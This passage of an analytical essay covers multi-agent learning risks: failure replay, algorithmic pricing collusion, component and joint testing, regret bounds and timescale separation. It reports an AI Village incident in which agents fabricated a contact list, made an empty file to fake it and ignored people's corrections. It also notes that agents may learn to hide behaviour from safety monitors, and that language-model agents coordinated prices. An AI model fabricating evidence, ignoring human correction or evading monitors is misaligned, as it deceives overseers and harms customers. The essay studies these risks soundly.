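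The flash crash is much harder to replay. The regulators had detailed records of orders and trades, but a record of what traders did doesn't show how they would have responded to a slower selling program. To work that out, investigators would need the other firms' programs, or good models of them, even if all those programs followed fixed rules.

How accurately a failure can be replayed therefore depends on access to records as well as on whether the system learns. A company that saved every version of a learning agent, along with its random draws and everything it observed, might be able to replay a failure more accurately than regulators could replay the events of 6 May. It would have to save much more than the makers of TCAS do, because the agent's policy could change at every step.

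### Who was changing the rules?

People kept changing these systems, which also complicates the claim that repairs last. If we count the programmers as part of each system, then each system was learning throughout.

Some of their changes led directly to failures. Knight installed its new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program that started on the day of the accident. On Wikipedia, an administrator told a bot called Cydebot to move pages into a renamed category but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, relied on. RussBot moved the pages back, and Cydebot moved them again. The two bots now had conflicting instructions, although their rules for following instructions hadn't changed.

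People also learned the wrong lessons. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The company restricted that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for trying to prevent only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring, without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. Another Knight system sent bad orders less than a year later.

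In markets and on networks, the people who revise the automated rules respond to one another. Trading firms rewrite their programs when competitors change their programs or regulators change their requirements. A new method of internet congestion control has to share links with older methods, so its success depends partly on what other engineers have already deployed. This is the same kind of co-adaptation as between the two shops that refit their forecasts.

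Agreeing on what bots should do can be harder than programming them. In a second conflict, other bots replaced Mathbot's links to redirects. Mathbot's developer wanted the links but other editors didn't, and they debated for two months and 17,500 words before agreeing on separate lists.

The accident record therefore mostly contrasts fast, automatic changes, of which it has very few examples, with slow changes made by people, rather than learning with no learning at all. The claim holds only in the narrower form that already applied to internet routing: a repair lasts until someone changes the rules or the conditions around them, which usually happens at an identifiable moment.

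Engineers may still not run a new test after a change. At Knight, seven years passed between the change that disabled Power Peg's counter and the accident. The change was deliberate and engineers could have tested it the same day, but the company had no written procedure requiring them to. An online learner that updates as often as Cursor Tab would go through more than 30,000 versions in seven years, so any retesting would have to be largely automatic.

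### The accidents nobody wrote up

Famous accidents are a biased sample because they are usually severe and investigators have usually explained them. A failure that nobody can reproduce is less likely to lead to a clear official report, so people who rely on the record probably overestimate how often engineers can reproduce failures. They may also overestimate how well repairs work, since an investigation often ends when someone proposes a fix.

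We can learn even less from the record about whether learning systems fail more often than fixed ones, because few learning systems were in use for most of this period. Suppose 990 fixed systems and 10 learning systems are in use, and that each year 1% of the fixed systems and 10% of the learning systems have a serious accident. We would expect about ten accidents a year in fixed systems and one in learning systems, even though a learning system is ten times as likely to have an accident. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many systems of each kind were running, for how long and in what conditions.

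Of the cases here, only the Wikipedia study comes close to such a count. Geiger and Halfaker started with every recorded revert between bots and then looked for conflicts among them. Most of the reverts were harmless. Tsvetkova and colleagues had given memorable examples of year-long fights, but only the full count showed how unusual real fights were. Nobody has a similar count of encounters between learning agents.

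## Pricing algorithms as a comparison of learners and fixed rules

Research on pricing offers better evidence than accident reports, which can't show whether a learning system does more damage than a fixed one would have done in its place. Economists have studied learners and fixed rules in similar model markets, where they can calculate what prices would be if the sellers simply competed. The amount by which prices exceed that level is a measure of the harm to customers.

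At the competitive price, no seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round. This price can be well above cost if customers see the products as somewhat different. The monopoly price earns the sellers the most in total. A price between the two isn't always evidence of collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that collusion is the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the high price.

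### Two learners in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made pairs of Q-learning programs compete as sellers. Each product cost 1 to make. If the sellers charged $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1's share of the customers was

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1},$$

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. In this market the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

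Both programs set their prices at the same moment, choosing from the same 15 options, with only the previous period's two prices as input. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 options for each, each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually did so less often. They couldn't communicate and had no information about demand.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

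$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration, it was between 70% and 90%. In the experiment examined most closely, it was 85%, which means that each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

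Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of their range, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years for sellers who change their prices every five minutes. But profits began to rise much earlier.

### What happened after a price cut

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both programs follow their learned policies.

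When pairs settled on a shared price, the most common one was 1.78. If one program was forced to cut its price from there, by a little or a lot, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the price war usually ended within five to seven periods. The program that had made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and over 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

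After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment, since a system drifting back to its resting point wouldn't cut prices further. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced cut with 80 separately trained pairs of programs and found a similar response.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they made only modest gains. When programs gave little weight to future profits, their gains were nearly as small. In one such test the gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price.

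These results are good evidence that the learned policies kept prices high. But by the time of the forced cuts, the policies had stopped changing, and each program was following a fixed table that gave one price for each of the 225 situations. Learning had produced the tables, but two ordinary programs using the same tables would have set the same prices.

### High prices from rules that never learn

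Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that fixed rules can raise prices in a different way. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

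The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fast retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual.

Brown and MacKay use a simple example to explain why a difference in speed can raise prices. Two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Seller 2's best reply to a price of $p_1$ is $(1+p_1)/2$. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

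Now suppose seller 1 can change its price only once a week, while seller 2's program gives the best reply almost immediately. If seller 1 knows this, it expects to earn

$$p_1\left(1 - p_1 + \frac{1+p_1}{2}\right) = \frac{p_1(3-p_1)}{2},$$

which is highest at $p_1 = 1.5$. Seller 2 then charges 1.25. Seller 1 earns 1.125 and seller 2 about 1.56, so both do better than under ordinary competition. Seller 1 has little reason to cut its price, because seller 2 would undercut it again before many customers had noticed.

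The slow seller may prefer to stay slow, because prices would return to 1 if both sellers could change their prices equally often and had no rule for following each other. In a version of the example where the fast seller reacts halfway through the period, a seller with the faster technology would give up as much as 8% of its profit to go back to the slower technology.

Prices can rise further if both sellers commit to rules that follow the other's price. Suppose each charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both rules hold only when each seller charges 1.5, which is the monopoly price in this example, and neither seller could earn more by abandoning its rule. Each knows that if it cuts its price, its rival will partly follow, and this deters cuts even though the rules don't record who cut first and there is no price war.

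Brown and MacKay prove that suitable linear pricing rules can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so the theory doesn't predict a single outcome. They also simulated firms that learned by trying out linear rules and keeping any change that raised profits, although each firm's program stayed fixed between revisions. These firms mostly ended up with prices above the competitive level.

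### Comparing the mechanisms

| | Learned punishment | A fast rule and a slow seller | Two rules that follow each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a price cut doesn't pay | It starts a price war that lasts several periods | The fast seller undercuts it almost at once | The rival follows it part of the way |
| Do policies change in use? | Yes, until learning finishes | No | No |
| Do the sellers need different speeds? | No | Yes | No, but both must react quickly |
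| Does it depend on the partner? | Yes, usually on one particular partner | The slow seller must expect the reaction | Yes, the two rules must fit together |

We can also compare the size of the effects by putting a slow and a fast seller into the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Suppose the slow seller sets its price first and the fast seller immediately responds with its own most profitable price. The slow seller then does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast seller charges about 1.55. Their average profit gain, measured as before, is about 39%, compared with 85% for the learners.

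So in this market a difference in speed produces a little less than half the extra profit that learning does. The calculation assumes that the fast seller reacts before any customers buy, which maximizes the effect. The learners also had the advantage of facing the same partner and the same demand for hundreds of thousands of periods. When Calvano and colleagues let a third seller enter and leave at random, the gain fell below 60%.

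The two mechanisms can also interact. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that collusion can increase when sellers use different pricing technology. Brown and MacKay mention an opposite effect, where a price war hurts sellers less if fixed rules already keep competitive prices fairly high, so the threat of one does less to prevent price cuts.

The 2021 version of Brown and MacKay's paper estimates that differences in pricing speed raised the five retailers' average prices by 5.2% and their profits by 9.6%. Brown and MacKay got these figures by fitting a model to the observed prices, not by watching retailers change their technology. The model assumes the retailers had the same costs and uses Google searches to estimate their market shares. Brown and MacKay couldn't see the retailers' software, so some of the programs may have been learning.

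### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the adoption of pricing software at German petrol stations. Because there was no list of which stations used it, they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing pattern that would be typical of such software. Most of these changes came around 2017, when the software became widely available.

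Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software in response to a change in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore also used adoption by each brand's headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at a single station. They found that adoption increased margins, the difference between what stations charge for petrol and what they pay for it.

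In the December 2020 preprint, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, by an estimated 28%. This suggests that the software changed how stations competed. If it had only helped them predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

It is much harder to tell whether the software learned. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), Assad and colleagues say that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Two of those colleagues, Clark and Ershov (2023), take the 2017 date from trade publications and describe the software as AI-driven. One cannot infer the software's learning rule from its name or its effect on prices.

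Brown and MacKay argue that the result for pairs of stations could reflect either collusion or two rules that follow each other's prices. The result fits less well with their model of a fast seller and a slow one, in which a single adopter would have been enough to raise prices. The timing of the increase can't show on its own which explanation is right, because even if margins rose long after adoption, station managers could have spent the intervening months adjusting fixed rules.

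### Would real sellers learn this way?

Several economists doubt that Q-learners would collude outside a simulation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work by den Boer and colleagues, who analyzed in detail how Q-learning works and argued that it wouldn't easily produce collusion. In another study in the survey, Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude. The survey also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

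Part of the disagreement is about whether the learners have discovered a good strategy or are making a shared mistake. If both programs in Calvano and colleagues' market happen to try the monopoly price in the same period, each earns about 0.34. If one tries it while the other charges the competitive price, the first earns about 0.12. A program that mostly tries high prices when its rival does will therefore overestimate how profitable they are. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Banchio and Mantegazza, who found that separate learners can synchronize in this way, and Abada and Lambin, who attribute the apparent collusion to poor exploration.

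If this explanation is right, high prices should depend on how the programs explore. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* describes work by Asker and colleagues in which prices became competitive when exploration favoured low prices.

Calvano and colleagues partly answer this criticism. In about half the runs of their main experiment, each program's final policy was an exact best reply to the other's. Across all runs, the programs fell short of the best payoff available against the other's policy by only 0.2% on average. So by the end, most pairs weren't making an expensive mistake. But the critics may still be right that the programs reached those policies only because both explored in a particular way, simultaneously and for a very long time.

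The objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly is weaker than it was in 2020. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learners using neural networks reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learners in some of its runs. They began to raise prices as soon as they were allowed to. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents based on language models agreed on minimum prices by the third round, with no change to their weights. Neither result shows that firms' current software does the same, and trying out prices on real customers would still cost a firm money.

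### Unfamiliar partners

A firm would probably train its pricing program in a simulation and then release it into a market against programs trained elsewhere. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this situation by training many pairs of Q-learners in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The pairs achieved average profit gains of 70–87%, depending on costs. The researchers then froze the policies and matched programs from different pairs.

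When the new partners had the same costs as the old ones, profits fell to about the competitive level on average and stayed there no matter how long the frozen programs kept playing. When the new partners had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, from 85% to about 20%, when they rematched their own programs.

Each program had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe two pairs that had settled on the same high price but responded differently to other prices. When the researchers matched one program from each pair, the two could end up in several patterns, depending on where they started. None of these was the high price that both had charged in training.

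High prices returned if the programs kept learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues considered this probably infeasible in a real market because it took so long. Calvano and colleagues' rematched programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, but with a somewhat lower profit gain.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs whose only input was their own previous price. In markets with higher costs, these programs often kept their prices high when paired with programs they hadn't trained with. Letting them continue to learn lowered profits. Whether the high prices amount to collusion in the usual sense is debatable, because a program that doesn't receive its rival's price can't directly punish a cut. The high prices may have lasted because neither program had learned that undercutting would be profitable.

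### Testing agents that learned together

Suppose an inspector lets two pricing programs learn together, freezes them, tests them as a pair and correctly finds that they set high prices. If the firms then sell the programs to shops whose rivals use other software, the finding may be wrong from the first day, even though neither program has changed, because prices also depend on the rivals' policies.

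In this case the error is good for customers, who end up paying less than the test predicts. But the error could easily be harmful when agents have learned to coordinate on something useful. Suppose one company trains two delivery robots together until one always waits at a doorway and the other always goes first. A second company does the same, and both pairs pass their tests. If robots from different companies then meet at a door, two that always go first will collide, and two that always wait will never get through.

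A pair of frozen pricing programs is easy to test thoroughly. Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs had 20 prices each, so a computer could quickly try all 400 possible starting points. This would reveal whether a pair that had settled on one price could end up charging different prices after a disturbance. Testing is harder when there are many possible partners, because fifty different programs make 1,225 pairs, and the results for one pair may be of little use in predicting those for another.

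Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its industry, which they can't do with a human manager. The experiments with unfamiliar partners show a weakness in this idea. A program that has learned to keep prices high with one particular rival might compete normally against the authority's simulated rivals. The authority would need the versions of both firms' programs that were running at the time.

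### What competition law would have to cover

Learned collusion poses a problem for antitrust policy, which, as Calvano and colleagues point out, typically targets explicit agreements. Their programs never communicated, and nobody had instructed them to collude. Eschenbaum and colleagues think authorities should pay more attention to how firms design their programs. If pricing specialists at rival firms settle on similar designs, separately trained programs may be able to keep prices high together.

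The effect of speed doesn't require collusion. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that earlier scholarship focused almost exclusively on collusion, although competing algorithms can raise prices without it. A rule against learned collusion would therefore not affect the fast and slow retailers.

In Brown and MacKay's example, requiring both sellers to set their prices at the same time, with no automatic reactions in between, would return prices to the competitive level. But the same rule wouldn't affect Calvano and colleagues' learners, because they already set their prices simultaneously.

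### How much of the harm comes from learning?

How much of the overcharging comes from learning depends on which fixed rules we compare the learners with. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, replacing the learners with one fast and one slow fixed-rule seller would reduce the profit gain from 85% to about 39%. By that comparison, learning accounts for slightly more than half of the overcharging. If we compare the learners with fixed copies of their own final policies, the difference disappears. There is no similar figure for real markets, because researchers can't see whether the software learns.

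High prices are therefore poor evidence for premise 3, that co-adaptation produces results of a different kind, because simple fixed rules can sustain them too. In Brown and MacKay's example, such rules reach the monopoly price. Learning matters more for how sellers arrive at these rules. A manager who writes a rule for following a rival's prices has made a decision that an investigator might find in an email, whereas two Q-learners can arrive at a punishment strategy that nobody chose.

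Learning also affects how long high prices last. Frozen programs lost most of their extra profit when their partners changed and could not recover it. Programs that continued to learn recovered much of it, so if an authority broke up one collusive pair, each program might learn to collude with its next rival.

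## What tests of single components can and cannot guarantee

Premise 4 holds that tests of fixed components cannot anticipate what learning agents will do together. Whether that is true depends on the kind of evidence an engineer has. A component test measures one agent alone or against a fixed partner. A joint test measures all the agents together, with one particular set of policies. A guarantee is a proof about one agent that holds whatever its partners do. If $J_i$ is the agent's payoff, $\pi_i$ its policy and $\sigma$ the behaviour of everyone else, including any learning they do, then a guarantee has the form

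$$J_i(\pi_i, \sigma) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

Littman's soccer player, with its strategy fixed, did well in a component test but lost every game to an opponent trained to beat it. A perfect player of his more cautious type would have been guaranteed to at least break even against any opponent.

### When two specifications predict the joint result

For some fixed components, separate tests are enough to predict how they will behave together. Control engineers use the small-gain condition for this. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Suppose components A and B have gains $g_A$ and $g_B$, and each one's output is the other's input. A disturbance of size $d$ comes back from its first trip around the loop no larger than $g_A g_B\, d$, from its second no larger than $(g_A g_B)^2 d$, and so on. If the product of the gains is below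 1, the total effect is at most

$$d\left(1 + g_A g_B + (g_A g_B)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{d}{1 - g_A g_B},$$

so the loop is stable. An engineer can measure each gain without ever connecting the two components.

Two tests of each program on its own would have been enough to reveal the problem with the pair behind the $23.7 million textbook. If the rival's price had been fixed at $40 in the first test and $140 in the second, the programs' prices would have risen by $99.83 and $127.06 between tests. Dividing by the $100 increase gives gains of 0.9983 and about 1.2706. Their product is 1.268, so the pair fails the condition. Neither seller needed to see the other's program to find this out, since Eisen worked out the ratios from public prices.

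A loop can fail the small-gain condition and still be stable. For example, one component might amplify only slow changes and the other only fast ones, so that no disturbance grows in both.

The condition also requires knowing the gain of the rest of the loop. In the simple model of the 2010 flash crash, the selling program's gain was 0.09, which its owner knew. The loop becomes unstable if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades, but the number of trades depended on other firms' programs. The condition also doesn't help much with all-or-nothing choices. A tiny change in timing can switch a robot at the doorway from "wait" to "go", so its gain has no useful upper limit.

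### Twenty agents with five versions each

When no such calculation is available, engineers have to run the components together. Suppose a system has 20 agents and each comes in five versions. The number of possible combinations is

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}.$$

Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three years, and some of the agents would probably have new versions before the tests were finished.

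Testing only pairs requires far fewer tests. With 190 pairs of agents and 25 version combinations per pair, the total is 4,750. But this would miss the failure in the three internet networks whose routes never settle. Without the third network, any two settle immediately, because one has to use its direct link and the other can then go through it. Testing every group of three would take 142,500 tests, which is still feasible for fast software, but a failure might occur only with four agents.

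Engineers can avoid much of this counting by limiting how strongly each component responds to the others. Suppose 20 sellers respond to one another's prices, and none changes its own price by more than 4 cents for each dollar that any one rival's price changes. If a seller's 19 rivals all changed their prices by a dollar, it would change its own by at most 76 cents. Every disturbance therefore shrinks by at least 24% a round, whichever versions the sellers run.

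A limit of this kind can also hold when programs learn. If the booksellers' programs had learned their ratios from sales, but fixed code had kept each ratio at or below 0.99, each round would have multiplied the price by at most about 0.98, whatever they learned, so the price could never have climbed. The price could still have fallen too far, and the limit would have stopped the second seller from charging more than its rival, which was the purpose of its rule.

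### A guarantee that survives learning opponents

Some learning algorithms have their own guarantees. Hedge, for example, gives each of $N$ actions a weight, starting at 1, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is what that action would have earned, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

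The proof compares two limits on the total weight. Suppose the best single action would have earned $G^*$ over $T$ rounds. Its weight alone ends at $e^{\eta G^*}$, so the total weight, which started at $N$, has grown by a factor of at least $e^{\eta G^*}/N$. But in a round where Hedge expects to earn $\bar g$, the total can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\eta \bar g + \eta^2/8}$. If $G$ is Hedge's total expected payoff, combining the two limits gives

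$$G^* - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left side is Hedge's regret. Choosing $\eta$ to minimize the right side gives a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 107 points, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The proof holds wherever the payoffs come from, so the opponents may be learning and may even have read Hedge's code. Suppose Hedge plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies and scores 1 for each win. Either "always heads" or "always tails" would have won at least 5,000 rounds, and with two actions the regret is at most 59. Hedge therefore wins at least 4,941 rounds on average. This guarantee about a single component is proved in advance and holds against opponents who adapt to it, so premise 4 is false if it covers every kind of evidence about components.

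Hedge requires data on what every action would have earned. EXP3, a similar algorithm that requires only the payoff of the action taken, has a regret limit of $\sqrt{7TN\ln N}$, which is about 1,270 points for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

The guarantee covers only the agent's own payoff. Two robots can have zero regret and still collide in a third of their encounters. Harm to customers or passers-by doesn't count towards regret unless a designer includes it in the payoff.

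### Opponents that respond to past actions

Even the agent's own protection is weaker than it looks, because standard regret leaves out how opponents would have reacted to different actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret instead. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned if it had played the best fixed action from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

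Policy regret can be much larger than regret. In one prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 0.6 points a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Hedge plays against an opponent that begins by cooperating and then copies Hedge's previous move. Betrayal earns more in any given round whatever the opponent does, so Hedge soon betrays almost every time and the opponent follows. After 10,000 rounds, Hedge has a little over 2,000 points. Its regret is at most 59, but it would have earned 6,000 by always cooperating, so its policy regret is nearly 4,000.

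The remedy that Arora and colleagues suggest is to repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and learn only from the batch's average payoff. With batches of ten, a switch to betrayal earns an average of 0.28, because the opponent retaliates from the second round. A switch back to cooperation earns 0.54. The learner can now see that cooperation pays. If an algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and the opponent reacts only to the last $m$ actions, with $m$ smaller than $\tau$, then the policy regret of the batched version is at most

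$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For EXP3 in this game, that comes to about 2,000 points, so the learner earns at least 4,000 on average, roughly twice what Hedge earned.

No algorithm can offer such a guarantee against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose a learner has ten possible first moves, and one of them makes its only supplier refuse all further business. The learner must choose at least one of the ten with a probability of 10% or more. If that is the move that makes the supplier refuse, the learner loses everything after the first round at least 10% of the time. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because none of its later actions make any difference.

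That opponent is unusually unforgiving. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) studied two self-interested players. Both players have low policy regret if both use learning algorithms with low ordinary regret, and a change in a few recent moves barely affects what either algorithm does next. Hedge and EXP3 meet these conditions. But this version of policy regret is based only on what would have happened if the player had changed its most recent moves, so it can miss an opponent's slower reactions. Each firm could check its own algorithm alone, but the guarantee requires both to pass. The guarantee also doesn't stop two Hedge learners from settling on mutual betrayal in the game above.

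### How developers test agents together

Nobody has a comparable proof for an agent based on a language model, so developers have to rely on trials, such as testing agents with unfamiliar partners. In Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, developers train a group of agents, and evaluators then place them among agents they didn't train with. Concordia tests language-model agents in a similar way, with another model narrating events. Such tests would catch pricing programs or robots that coordinate only with the partners they trained with. But the unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot don't learn during the test, so it doesn't show what would happen if they began to adapt.

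The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, makes more detailed recommendations in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. Where one company runs all the agents, the institute suggests starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions in a sandbox, then gradually making the test more realistic. It also recommends deliberately causing faults where agents depend on one another, for example by delaying a reply, corrupting an intermediate result or removing an agent.

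When agents from several companies interact, no single company can assemble the whole system, because it can't inspect or copy its rivals' agents. The institute proposes requiring companies that share a platform to test their agents together in a common sandbox. If that isn't possible, a company can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, perhaps using copies of its own, though the institute considers this less valid. Copies seem to be especially poor stand-ins, since agents that run on the same model tend to act alike. On the open internet, where an agent could meet anyone, the institute recommends testing it against people who play a hostile partner.

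The institute says these tests may prove little because there is "a wide validity gap" between what developers evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards. Adding agents multiplies the system's possible states, the same starting point can lead to different results, and the agents adapt to one another. Developers respond by simplifying the simulations. They also often use language models to judge the results, and these models may share the agents' blind spots. Hostile testing can reveal a dangerous ability with a single example, but no number of clean tests can show that an agent lacks an ability it would have reason to hide.

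The institute's earlier guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), warns that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only once agents adapt to each other's strategies. Close human supervision during a pilot project may also hide coordination problems that emerge when people supervise less closely.

The guide suggests multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. But if a simulation produces no failures, any multiple of the observed rate is still zero. Testers could instead multiply the highest rate consistent with their results. After 300 independent runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate in simulation is below about 1%. With a safety factor of five, they would plan for about 5%. The factor of five would still be mostly a guess. To choose it properly,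 testers would need to compare many simulations with what happened after deployment, but the institute notes that companies rarely publish their failures.

### When a joint test expires

How long a joint test of learners stays valid depends on how far their policies move from the ones in the test. Suppose a test measured harm $H_0$ and the acceptable limit is $L$. If harm rises by at most $K$ for each unit that the policies move, and each round of updates moves them by at most $\delta$ in total, the test supports the claim of safety for at least

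$$n = \frac{L - H_0}{K\delta}$$

rounds of updates.

For example, suppose two doorway robots with waits of 0.5 and 4 seconds collide twice in every 1,000 encounters, and their owner will accept ten. Tests of nearby waits show that collisions rise by at most ten per 1,000 for each second that either wait changes. If every update changes each wait by up to 0.01 seconds, collisions will stay within the owner's limit for at least 40 updates. After that, the robots may still be safe, but the tests no longer guarantee it. If learning settles close to the tested waits, the guarantee may last indefinitely.

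$K$ is hard to find. Testers can estimate it for a pair of waiting times, but there may be no useful limit if a small change makes a new strategy possible, as happened when the seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride boxes.

Developers can also test the learning process itself by starting many groups of agents from the same initial policies and letting each group learn together for as long as it will once deployed. The result would still apply after the policies changed, because the test includes those changes. But it would cover only the period tested, so ten simulated weeks would be no evidence about week eleven. It would also apply only if the learning rules and partners stayed the same.

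An agent's partners often change after it is tested. The Gradient Institute imagines a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of competitors. Six months later, dozens of agents from many companies are competing for the same tables, and the original result is out of date even if the agent hasn't changed. The institute's earlier guide says that for agents based on language models, even rewording a prompt or adding a tool creates a different agent.

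### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can show whether a joint test still applies. The Gradient Institute recommends measuring an agent's behaviour against the company's own baseline. For example, engineers could give the agent the same situations every day, compare its responses with those from the day of the test, and repeat the joint test if they drift too far. But this daily check is itself a component test, so it can detect that an agent has changed but not whether the change is dangerous in combination with changes in other agents.

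Engineers therefore also need to watch the joint outcome, such as collisions or prices, and be able to stop the system. In the textbook case, an alarm that paused both programs above $200 would have worked even if it checked the price only once every five rounds. Rising 26.8% a round, a price just below $200 at one check would have reached at most about $657 by the next. The same delay would be too long if a single failure could kill someone.

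A company usually sees only its own agents, so it may miss a pattern that spans several firms. For shared marketplaces, the institute suggests that the operator monitor all the agents, with automatic pauses when too many act in unison. The open internet has no operator to do this.

Noticing a problem may not be enough to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

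Monitoring can also fail because agents learn from it. If developers reward agents for not triggering a monitor, the agents may learn to hide the behaviour it is meant to detect instead of stopping it. The institute therefore advises developers not to use scores from safety monitors to train the agents.

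## Making some agents learn more slowly than others

Learning agents drift away from the policies that engineers tested, even with better monitoring. Timescale separation is meant to make this drift more orderly by having some agents learn much more slowly than others, so that each fast learner faces a nearly fixed partner.

Suppose one doorway robot adjusts its waiting time after every encounter, while the other makes one small change a month. Over a few days, the slow robot's waiting time stays the same, so the fast robot's environment is almost stationary and it can settle on the best reply. When the slow robot changes its waiting time, the fast one soon settles again. The slow robot therefore learns from its results against a settled partner, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a "quasi-static" environment.

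### Borkar's condition

The mathematician Vivek Borkar made this idea precise in 1997. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, restate his theorem in a form that suits games. Let $u_n$ be the slow agent's policy after $n$ updates and $v_n$ the fast agent's:

$$u_{n+1} = u_n + a_n\,[\,f(u_n, v_n) + \text{noise}\,], \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n + b_n\,[\,g(u_n, v_n) + \text{noise}\,].$$

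Both step sizes must shrink in the way that Q-learning requires, and the slow agent's must shrink faster:

$$\frac{a_n}{b_n} \to 0.$$

A constant ratio of 1 to 100 may work well in practice, but it doesn't meet this condition.

People often forget the theorem's other main requirement. If the slow agent stopped at any policy $u$, the fast agent would have to end up at the same reply, $v^*(u)$, wherever it started. That reply must also change gradually as $u$ changes. If all this holds, the gap between $v_n$ and $v^*(u_n)$ shrinks to zero, and in the long run the slow agent behaves like a single learner following

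$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(u, v^*(u)).$$

The theorem reduces two learning problems to one, but the slow agent could still cycle in that one. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to Markovian noise, where each observation can depend on the one before, as it does for an agent moving through an environment. Its convergence proof still assumes that the fast and slow learners each have a unique attracting solution.

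In many useful systems, the fast learners could settle into more than one arrangement for the same behavior by the slow learner. Suppose two robots quickly learn which of them should wait at a doorway, while a dispatcher slowly adjusts how many parcels to send through it. For any number of parcels, either robot could end up as the one that waits. The dispatcher learns from whichever arrangement the robots reach, so what it has learned could become wrong if an accident reverses their roles.

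### Matching pennies at two speeds

In the earlier game of matching pennies, each player's bias changed at every step by 0.2 times the other's, and the pair spiralled outward. Cutting the mismatcher's coefficient to 0.002 gives

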